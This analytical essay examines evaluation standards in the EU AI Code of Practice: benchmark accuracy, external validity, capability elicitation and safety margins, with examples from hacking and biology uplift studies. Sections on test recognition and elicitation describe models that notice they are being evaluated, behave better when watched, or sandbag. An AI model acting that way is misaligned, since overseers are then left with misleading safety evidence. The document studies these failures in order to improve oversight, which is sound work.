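No provider could meet the standard "as accurate as scientifically possible" if it is read literally, because adding tasks can always narrow the error bars further. Halving the width of an error bar takes four times as many tasks, so a provider with 100 tasks could write 400, then 1,600, and still not reach the limit. Researchers who set high standards for benchmarks do not demand this much. Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist, and Zhu and colleagues accept that avoiding every fault is sometimes not feasible.

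The best reply is that the Code also has a principle of proportionality. Its recitals call for risk assessment proportionate to the risks and for simpler ways for smaller companies to comply. The exemption for lighter-touch evaluations fits this principle.

This reply is not conclusive. The recital on proportionality specifically mentions the level of detail in documentation and reporting, but not accuracy, and the definition contains no exception for cost. A provider that relied on proportionality would therefore need the AI Office to read the Code the same way.

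The AI Office could sensibly do so, at least for sample sizes, and ask whether more accuracy could change the provider's decision. Suppose a risk tier starts at a score of 50%. A model that passes 30 of 100 sound, independent tasks is clearly below the tier, since the interval ends at 39%, so further tasks would add little. A model that passes 45 of 100 has an interval of 35–55% and could be on either side. If its score stayed at 45%, the provider would need about 380 tasks to show that the model was below 50%.

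Proportionality is a much weaker excuse for faulty scoring. Having five engineers audit every task is expensive, but a provider could check with little effort whether a program that does nothing passes, and could read the trajectories of a few surprising successes and failures in an afternoon. A provider that skips such checks can hardly claim that its results are "as accurate as possible", however that phrase is interpreted.

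Proportionality requires the most accuracy in tests for the most severe risks, where it is also hardest to achieve. These tests may need scarce experts, secure laboratories or weeks of work per task, so a provider may manage only a few dozen tasks. If a model passes 12 of 40 tasks, the provider can pay for more tasks, or it can apply the Code's safety margin by choosing safeguards as if the model had passed 44%, the top of the confidence interval.

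## External validity, or accuracy beyond the test

A hacking test can have fresh tasks, correct scoring and narrow error bars but still reveal little about what the model could do to a real company. Under the glossary by Samwald and colleagues, a test has external validity only if it is "suitably calibrated" for its results to serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test.

Providers may show external validity by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how diverse it is. For a hacking test, a provider might report that its practice network has 20 machines, all running the same operating system, while a large company's network has thousands of machines. As with internal validity, these kinds of evidence are examples, not requirements.

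### From a score to a risk

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks. If the test has internal validity, the model can solve roughly 60% of similar tasks under the same conditions. But the provider wants to know whether criminals could use the model to shut down a hospital. For the score to be evidence that they could, the hospital's network must resemble the test network, the criminals must get as much out of the model as the testers did, and the hospital's defences must fail.

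The Code's definition of external validity concerns the model's behaviour, not the harm that follows. The provider has to address that harm when it works out how harm could come about and how likely it is. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) points out that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a less advanced model can still be dangerous.

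Even inferring the model's behaviour from its score can go wrong. Test tasks are often tidier than real ones, which can make a model look more capable than it is. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Benchmarks that use images from scientific papers may miss this ambiguity.

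Many tests also leave out the human user, which can bias the result either way. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the best hacking models still need people to direct them and check their work. A skilled hacker might therefore achieve more with such a model than it achieves alone in a test, while a beginner might achieve less because they may not know what to ask or when the model is wrong.

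Defenders are often missing too. If nobody is watching the practice network, the model can make noisy mistakes that would end a real attack.

Finally, the provider may test a different version from the one people use, or give it fewer tools than users have. The Code makes it harder to test one convenient version and ignore the others, because its definition of "model" for risk assessment generally includes the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. The Code's rules on elicitation separately require providers to match the tools of real users.

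### Hacking benchmarks and real software

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, so that they could secure their software. Anthropic said the model was a large improvement at finding software flaws and at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several benchmarks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compiles the public evidence.

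The evidence for exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The sceptics were relying partly on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 but much weaker than the version Anthropic's partners received. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated.

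The index still only partly reflects real attacks. One of its benchmarks, ExploitGym, contains 898 real flaws but disables the standard protections that make flaws harder to exploit. Another, ExploitBench, leaves such protections on. Mythos Preview made big gains on both, which is better evidence about real attacks than a gain on ExploitGym alone.

No unsaturated benchmark existed for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI used real-world data. It counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

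This apparently huge practical gain may partly reflect greater effort, since Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million in usage credits, which led organisations to search much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

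The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software library, had already used several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than earlier tools. But curl is a single project, and after so many audits there may have been little left for any model to find.

Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws. The model's advantage probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, which saves human reviewers time.

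Real-world data is therefore not automatically better than a benchmark. The flaws were real, but nobody had controlled how much money and effort went into finding them. A fairer comparison would give an old model and a new one the same code and the same budget.

### Written tests and laboratory work

Biology has had an unusually direct check of whether test results carry over to the real world. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model had by early 2025 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether such a model could help a beginner do the work by hand.

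Two human uplift studies tested how beginners performed with AI models from mid-2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested them on written and computer tasks, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a laboratory. In both studies, the comparison group had the internet but no AI models.

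| | Written and computer tasks | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
| Beginners | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over 8 weeks |
| Main result | Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63–6.87) | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without completed the core tasks |

On the written tests, beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The non-profit Active Site ran the laboratory trial, which randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. Participants worked without help from staff on tasks that model the process of making a virus, and the assessors did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

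The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI in the laboratory. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Either a modest benefit or none is plausible, but a fourfold benefit, as in the written tests, looks unlikely for those models and those beginners.

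The trial was by far the largest of its kind. Two earlier laboratory trials listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had 8 and 10 participants, and neither found a clear effect.

The result also surprised people who study these risks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. Expert judgment, which providers often need to estimate risk from a test score, was therefore very inaccurate in this case.

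The gap has several possible causes. Beginners may not recognise bad advice or know what to ask next, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. In Zhang and colleagues' written tests, too, models working alone often did better than beginners using them. Many people also assumed that the laboratory participants had good instructions but lacked practical skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) cast doubt on that assumption in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They re-examined participants' chats and notebooks for one task that began with a decision they could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing the right materials, but many of them had also ordered wrong ones and used those instead. Only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.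 The AI group's success rate at the practical part could therefore have been as high as 41%, not 21%, though some of the others might have failed at it even with the right materials and method.

The models' wrong advice was partly responsible, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A provider that cited the trial today as evidence that its newest model is safe would be assuming that the model gives advice as bad as its predecessors did.

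### When models recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test. The model might then behave well because it expects someone to check, behave badly because it expects no real consequences, or underperform on purpose.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models read 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and answered questions such as whether each exchange was part of an evaluation. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

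These scores show what a model can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what it would notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly, which the researchers could not check.

The usual evidence of unprompted awareness is what a model writes in its reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs designed to detect scheming. These figures are lower bounds because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

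Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers strengthened or weakened the internal signals that go with test awareness.

A simple calculation shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the tasks in a safety test and always behaves well on those, but misbehaves on 10% of the tasks that it takes for real use. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is:

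0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 10% = 1%

If the model rarely mistakes real use for a test, the rate after release would be close to 10%. Adding tasks would not reveal the difference.

The problem affects reassuring results the most. A model that breaks into a practice network without cheating is able to do so, whatever it believed about the network, but a model that fails or refuses to try may have been holding back. Providers need these failures and refusals as evidence when they argue that a model is safe to release.

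Li and colleagues recommend that testers measure how easily a model can recognise each test as a test, and report this alongside the results. The Code lists a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk, but the glossary does not mention this ability under external validity. A provider could therefore describe its test environment in detail without ever checking whether the model recognised it as a test.

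### Is documenting the gaps enough?

Documentation alone mostly tells readers that a result may not hold outside the test. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a study in which a small group of beginners wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The study compared the help they got from Reflection's Beam model with the help from an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection disclosed that nobody had tried the plans in a laboratory, that the study did not measure practical skill or access to materials, and that the result was not statistically significant. It still used the study as one input when judging how much risk Beam would add.

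Reflection was right to disclose these limits, which help readers decide how much weight to give the study. But they do not show what a beginner could do with Beam. A provider that listed every gap this way would supply the evidence the glossary suggests, but it might still not meet the definition, which requires the test to be calibrated, and the AI Office could reasonably ask it for more.

A list of gaps is more useful if the provider also explains which way each one biases the result. Failure on a test that is easier than the real world is reassuring, because a model that cannot exploit flaws with the standard protections off probably cannot do so with them on. If the test is harder than the real world, failure is little evidence that the model would also fail in practice.

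Test conditions often make a task easier than it would be in the real world in some ways and harder in others. Participants in the laboratory trial had a fully equipped laboratory and used models without the usual safety filters, which made the work easier than it would be for most criminals. But they had only eight weeks to work and four hours of training in using AI, and a determined group could take longer and learn more. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

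Biology benchmarks used to support the argument that if a model knew less than experts even on tidy written questions, it was unlikely to be much help in a laboratory. METR notes that models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so the benchmarks can no longer rule out the risk on their own. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that many of the tasks are no longer informative, although some harder ones still are.

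Testing a model in varied environments gives better evidence of external validity than describing the gaps between the test and real conditions. If a model fails on ten networks with different software, layouts and defences, it is more likely to fail on an eleventh than if the ten had been alike. But the networks must differ in ways that affect the model's performance. Tests on ten networks without security staff, for example, would not show how the model performs against a staffed one.

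A provider can also check how well its earlier tests predicted what happened. This matters for the Code's safety margin, which must take into account uncertainties in the assessment, such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If users of a previous model soon did things its tests had suggested were impossible, the provider should allow a wider margin for the next model. It may also have to update its Model Report. But disasters are rare, so there will be few outcomes to compare with the predictions for the worst risks.

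METR suggests running large trials perhaps twice a year to validate the benchmarks that companies use for each new model. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running, so a separate trial for every release would be impractical. Under this plan, a company might release a model and learn months later that it needed stronger safeguards. METR accepts that this is tolerable only if the company can still add those safeguards and the danger in the meantime is low. A company cannot take back a model that people have downloaded, so it would need stronger evidence before making one available for download.

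## Eliciting a model's full capabilities

A model may fail a hacking test because it is bad at hacking, but it may also have run out of time, lacked a tool that any attacker would have, or refused to try. Good elicitation is meant to rule out these other explanations. Under-elicitation, which is testing that leaves some attainable capability unmeasured, makes a model look safer than it is.

A provider that argues its model is safe has to rely on the model's failures in tests, but a hundred failed attempts at a break-in show only that the model did not succeed with one particular setup. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) often assume that a model probably cannot cause harm with a capability it does not show in tests. The weaker the elicitation in those tests, the less reliable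 this assumption is.

### What Appendix 3.2 requires

Appendix 3.2 of the Code of Practice requires elicitation techniques that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A provider that relies on a low score therefore also needs reason to believe that the model was not sandbagging.

The appendix sets two minimums. The provider must at least match:

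- the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the provider's risk scenario
- the context in which it expects people to use the model, including similar scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts).

Under the first minimum, if the scenario involves a criminal gang with skilled programmers, the testers have to get as much out of the model as the gang would. If the gang could download the model, the testers must also consider retrained versions.

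The second minimum covers products that the provider plans or is considering. It also covers ways people already use similar models, if the provider knows of them and cannot rule out that its own model will be used the same way. For example, if customers already connect a rival's model to network-scanning software, the provider should test its own model with such software too.

The first minimum has a weakness because the provider writes the scenarios. A provider that considers only amateur attackers can stop testing much earlier than one that considers a well-funded group. The Code's rules on protecting models from theft describe one attacker in detail, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code does not apply this description to elicitation. But signatories must protect their models against such a group, so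 the AI Office could reasonably ask whether they also tested what the group could do with the model.

### Six ways to get more out of a model

The Code names six techniques as examples:

- Test-time compute is the computing power that a model uses while it works on a task. Testers usually count it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A larger budget lets the model reason for longer, check its work and recover from mistakes.
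- Rate limits cap how many requests a model accepts in a given period. If a test exceeds the limit, the model's host returns an error, which careless scoring counts as a wrong answer.
- Scaffolding can be a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. A more elaborate scaffold might have one copy of the model plan the work and another review it.
- Tools let a model do more than write text. A model that cannot run its own attack program, for instance, cannot find out why the program fails.
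- Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It can stop a model from refusing, or familiarise it with an unusual kind of task.
- Prompt engineering means improving the instructions, perhaps just by telling the model not to give up early.

Some obstacles to eliciting a model's full capabilities are routine engineering problems. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies and counted errors as failures. Rate limits substantially lowered the scores for some hosts, although the models were the same. Anthropic describes a similar problem in which a momentary spike in memory use can make the test system shut down an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

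Fine-tuning may be the most trustworthy elicitation technique. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared techniques on models with deliberately hidden capabilities. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning brought the capability out, and the paper recommends using it wherever possible. With enough examples, however, fine-tuning can teach a model something new, so a high score afterwards does not prove that the model already had the ability. This hardly matters if an attacker could retrain the model in the same way, but it matters more if the provider keeps the model on its own servers and lets nobody else retrain it.

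### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker can run a model against the same target again and again, so a success rate that looks low for one attempt can be high over many. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At 5% per attempt, this comes to 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% over ten attempts and 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% over a hundred. Even much lower rates add up:

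| Success rate on one attempt | Over 10 attempts | Over 100 attempts | Over 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | More than 99.9% |

The formula overstates the danger if attempts are not independent. A model might solve 5 of 100 tasks every time and never solve the other 95. Its average would also be 5%, and it would still solve only 5% of the tasks after a hundred attempts at each. Testers can tell the two cases apart by repeating each task and recording its results separately.

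The attacker also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. This is easy in hacking, where the attacker either gets in or does not. But someone with a hundred recipes for growing a virus would have to try them in a laboratory, and each trial could take weeks.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much it helps models to be told whether their answers are right. They let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting raised scores by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. On a coding benchmark, the gains were 16 and 13 points. Feedback may have mattered less there because a model can run its code to see whether it works.

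### How far scores rise

McFadyen and colleagues also gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, larger token budgets than testers usually allow. They counted a task as solved if any of the model's answers was correct, which suits an attacker who can recognise success. The average gains over the usual budget varied greatly:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Average gain |
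|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (hard version) | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

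The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain, since it comes from only 12 problems and differed widely between models. The usual budgets on the two software benchmarks were already large, so the small gains there do not show that compute is unimportant. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench is a real exception to the pattern of gains from extra compute. Extra tokens seem to help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

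Compute makes a large difference in hacking tests. In March 2026, AISI and the AI security company Irregular published results from their private test suites. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average attempt cost about $10, which many attackers could afford.

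AISI later estimated the longest hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster. The Code separately requires providers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached. A provider that tests every model on a small budget could get both the current score and that date wrong.

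Many software benchmarks still cap compute at only around $1 to $10 per task, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). MirrorCode, a newer benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

Evaluators sometimes set a low token cap deliberately. AISI used a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its time estimates because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate the estimates, and because the cap made models comparable. These are good reasons when the aim is to track progress, but they don't justify a low cap when a provider wants to show that its model is safe.

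The evidence on scaffolding is more mixed. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on the same 139 general-assistant tasks with three scaffolds. On the harder tasks, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but by only 6 points for GPT-5.5. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software defect, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also came with different tools, which may explain part of the difference. Among the three Anthropic models, the strongest gained the most from a better scaffold on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

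Effects were much smaller in other comparisons. METR (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, significantly outperformed METR's general-purpose scaffolds on long tasks. METR also raised the token budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the result barely changed.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, but changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. A 40-fold reduction in tokens could let an attacker with a fixed budget make 40 times as many attempts, so a scaffold can matter even when it hardly affects the pass rate.

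Because the gains differ so much between models and tasks, a provider has to vary the budget and the scaffold in its own tests and see how the scores change. It cannot run a quick test and add a standard correction.

### What companies have disclosed

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' reported elicitation methods with Appendix 3.2, using one model from each. Three companies had described some methods:

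- Anthropic reported flexible token limits, repeated attempts, tools and scaffolding for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also revised its prompts after studying failures, and in some tests it used a version of the model without the usual refusals.
- OpenAI reported 12 attempts at each hacking challenge for GPT-5. It said it had also used retraining, scaffolding and prompting where relevant, but not in which tests.
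- Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with tools, scaffolding and prompt engineering.

For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the entry was "Not Mentioned". These companies may still have done elicitation, and some of the models, such as DeepSeek's R1, came out before the Code. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Code, but xAI has, which makes its omission more awkward. The AI Office may know more than the public, because signatories must describe their elicitation in the Model Report.

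The comparison also shows only which methods a company mentioned, not whether it used them well enough. A model that succeeds at a hacking challenge on 1% of attempts has only an 11% chance of solving it in 12 attempts, so OpenAI's testers would usually have recorded a failure. An attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of success.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on risk assessment as a whole. Three received a C+, the highest grade given, and four received an F. These grades cover six indicators, so they are only indirect evidence about elicitation.

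*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looked more closely at whether companies justify their methods. It gave one company's framework 50% on this criterion. The framework named prompting, fine-tuning and tools, but did not explain why these would match what attackers could do. Listing techniques is not enough under Appendix 3.2, which requires signatories to achieve that match.

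### The safety margin

The safety margin in Measure 4.1 of the Code must account for some shortfall in elicitation, as well as for improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment and safeguards that people get around. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be, only that it must be "appropriate for the systemic risk". The provider must give details of the margin in its Model Report.

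A provider could estimate part of the margin from its own test results. Suppose its next risk tier for hacking starts at a 50% success rate, and its model scores as follows:

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 22% |
| 5 million | 26% |
| 10 million | 30% |

If the provider reports only the last figure, the model will seem to be 20 points below the tier, and readers won't know that each doubling of the budget adds four points. If this continued for another four doublings, an attacker who used 160 million tokens per attempt would reach about 46%. At AISI's prices, such an attempt would probably cost less than $200. A slightly better scaffold might add the remaining four points, so the provider should probably apply the next tier's safeguards already.

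Providers can also use past under-elicitation to estimate the margin. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a software benchmark with little elicitation and 62% with much more. Testers who had seen only the first score would have needed a margin of 29 points. That model is now old, so the number shouldn't be reused, but providers could make the same comparison for each of their recent models. This would show how much users typically gained after release, though gains from a completely new technique could still exceed the margin.

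A provider that puts a model in a higher tier will usually rely more on its safeguards, and Appendix 3.3 then requires more extensive tests of whether they withstand attack. A failed attack leaves the same doubt as a failed task, because a more persistent attacker might have succeeded.

### What could justify an upper limit?

No provider can prove that it found everything a model can do, because there is always another prompt, tool or scaffold to try. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that tests of a model's behaviour can show that it has at least a certain level of ability, but cannot set an upper limit unless the model cooperates. A model that holds back can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly states that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability.

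The Code defines elicitation as work to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". This makes the duty to "minimise" under-elicitation more manageable, since read literally it would never end. The provider has to show that nobody is likely to get much more out of the model with the resources they would realistically have. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulation should make developers state and justify the assumption that their elicitation was adequate. If a provider names the attacker, budget and techniques it assumed, the AI Office can question those specific assumptions.

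A provider can support such a claim by making more attempts than the attacker, but this is expensive. If a provider makes *n* independent attempts at a task and all of them fail, it can be 95% confident that the success rate per attempt is below about 3/*n*. If the rate were 3/*n*, an attacker who also made *n* attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The provider must make ten times as many attempts as the attacker to limit that chance to 26%, and a hundred times as many to limit it to 3%.

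Against an amateur who makes 20 attempts, the provider would need 2,000, which would cost about $20,000 per task at $10 per attempt. The group in the Code's rules on theft could afford roughly 100,000 attempts if it spent its whole €1 million. The provider would then need 10 million attempts, which would cost about $100 million. Repetition alone can therefore support a limit for amateurs but not for well-funded groups.

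Evidence that scores have stopped rising takes fewer resources to collect. If a model's success rate with each of several scaffolds stays the same as the budget grows tenfold, more compute probably will not help. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this basis. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that a flat curve may reflect the test setup rather than the model. A model that lacked the right tool or was sandbagging would level off early however many tokens it had.

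If a model still fails a task after its developers fine-tune it on similar tasks, refusal or confusion about the format is a less likely explanation. Failure on an easier version of the task, such as one that gives the model the first half of a working attack, also suggests that the model lacks the capability.

A separate team may think of techniques that the provider missed, so it is also useful evidence if that team fails to get a higher score. But outsiders often depend on what the developer tells them. METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max listed, among the assumptions behind its conclusions, that METR had received any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to drastically improve performance. If that was wrong, METR could have badly underestimated the model's capabilities.

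This evidence is most convincing for a model that is far below a risk tier, fails even simplified tasks and gains nothing from retraining or a larger budget. The most capable models often do not fit that description. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on AISI's hacking tasks, and the scores of all ten were still rising at 50 million tokens. A provider with results like these can report a minimum level of ability but has little basis for a maximum. It would do better to assume that the model has the dangerous capability and base the case for release on its safeguards.

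## The duty to use state-of-the-art methods

The Code requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art" so that they keep up with new discoveries about testing. For example, AISI found in March 2026 that models solved more hacking tasks when given larger token budgets. After that, even a provider that had carefully tested its model with 10 million tokens had reason to think its method was too weak.

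### Best practice and the state of the art

People often use "best practice" and "state of the art" to mean the same thing, but the glossary by Samwald and colleagues ranks one above the other:

- A best practice is a method that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess or reduce those risks at a given time.
- The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice".
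- An appropriate method is suitable and necessary for its purpose. It may be a best practice, the state of the art or something newer still.

If all the large providers test models' hacking ability with tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and agree that this is the best method, it is best practice. If a university publishes a sound test with week-long tasks, that test may be the state of the art even before any provider uses it.

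The Code requires at least the state of the art, not just best practice, for most of the full assessment before release. This covers the evaluations, the elicitation, the tests of safeguards and the methods for modelling and estimating risk. The same standard applies to the light-weight benchmarks that a provider uses to show that a new model is similarly safe or safer. The safeguards themselves only have to be "appropriate", so best practice may sometimes be enough for them.

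Taken literally, the ranking means that if every provider accepted the most advanced known method as the best, that method would become best practice, and the state of the art would have to be something beyond it. The AI Office can hardly demand a method that nobody has invented, so it will presumably accept the best one available.

### When an older method is enough

Recital (a) of the Code allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A provider whose model is far worse at hacking than the best models could therefore run an old benchmark of easy exercises instead of an expensive test on a simulated network.

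But "conclusively" is a demanding standard. Even if the model failed every task, the provider would need about 380 tasks, along with good elicitation, to limit the model's plausible success rate to 1%. A provider can use the exception to avoid the cost of building a harder test, but it still has to run the easy one well.

It is also unclear whether the exception applies to evaluations at all. Recital (a) concerns "appropriate measures", whereas Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations and mentions no exception. In EU legislation, recitals help to interpret the binding provisions but cannot override them. The Code is not legislation, however, and another recital says it should be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. Making a provider run an expensive test to confirm what a cheap one had already proved would do little to serve that purpose.

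Under recital (f), a provider that achieves equal or better safety by more efficient means is advancing the state of the art. An automated test that reliably predicted the results of laboratory trials might qualify, but the provider would need results from some trials to show that the predictions were reliable.

### Justifying a method and keeping it current

Measure 10.1 of the Code requires providers to keep track of their justification for relying on a particular method, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The Code does not expressly require providers to compare methods before choosing one, but a provider can hardly justify a claim that its method is at the forefront without looking at the alternatives.

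To justify its choice of hacking test convincingly, a provider might list the benchmarks and simulated networks it considered and say which ones its model had already saturated. It could then explain why the chosen test resembles the attack in its risk scenario more closely than the others do, and what the test leaves out, such as human defenders. Noting that many companies use the same benchmark would show only that the benchmark is popular.

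Providers do not have to keep these justifications in one place, and the Code does not specify when they must write them. A provider could run several tests, pick the one with the most reassuring result and then explain why it was the best choice. Providers must report all relevant results, which should expose this, but only if they include the other tests.

Preregistration, in which researchers settle their method before they collect data, would be better protection. The Code does not require it, although NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, describes it as best practice for AI evaluations.

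A method that was good enough at release can become inadequate later. Under Measure 7.6, the grounds for updating a Model Report include developments that materially improve evaluation methods or materially undermine the external validity of earlier tests.

Much depends on the word "materially". A better way to test persuasion would not change a provider's conclusions about hacking, but AISI's finding about token budgets could change them if the provider had used small budgets and its model was close to the next risk tier.

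The provider must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for it. This could favour a company that pays little attention to new research. Providers must also update the reports on the most capable models every six months, which limits the delay, but that duty has exceptions.

### How quickly methods age

This field can change a lot in six months. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in its original test took people eight hours or less.

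In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Using harder tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year and takes just over six months to go from 8 hours to 27.

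This matters for loss of control, because the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. A provider might argue that its model cannot do such research alone because it fails most eight-hour tasks. If its next model passes nearly all of them, the test cannot show whether that model could work alone for two days or a month.

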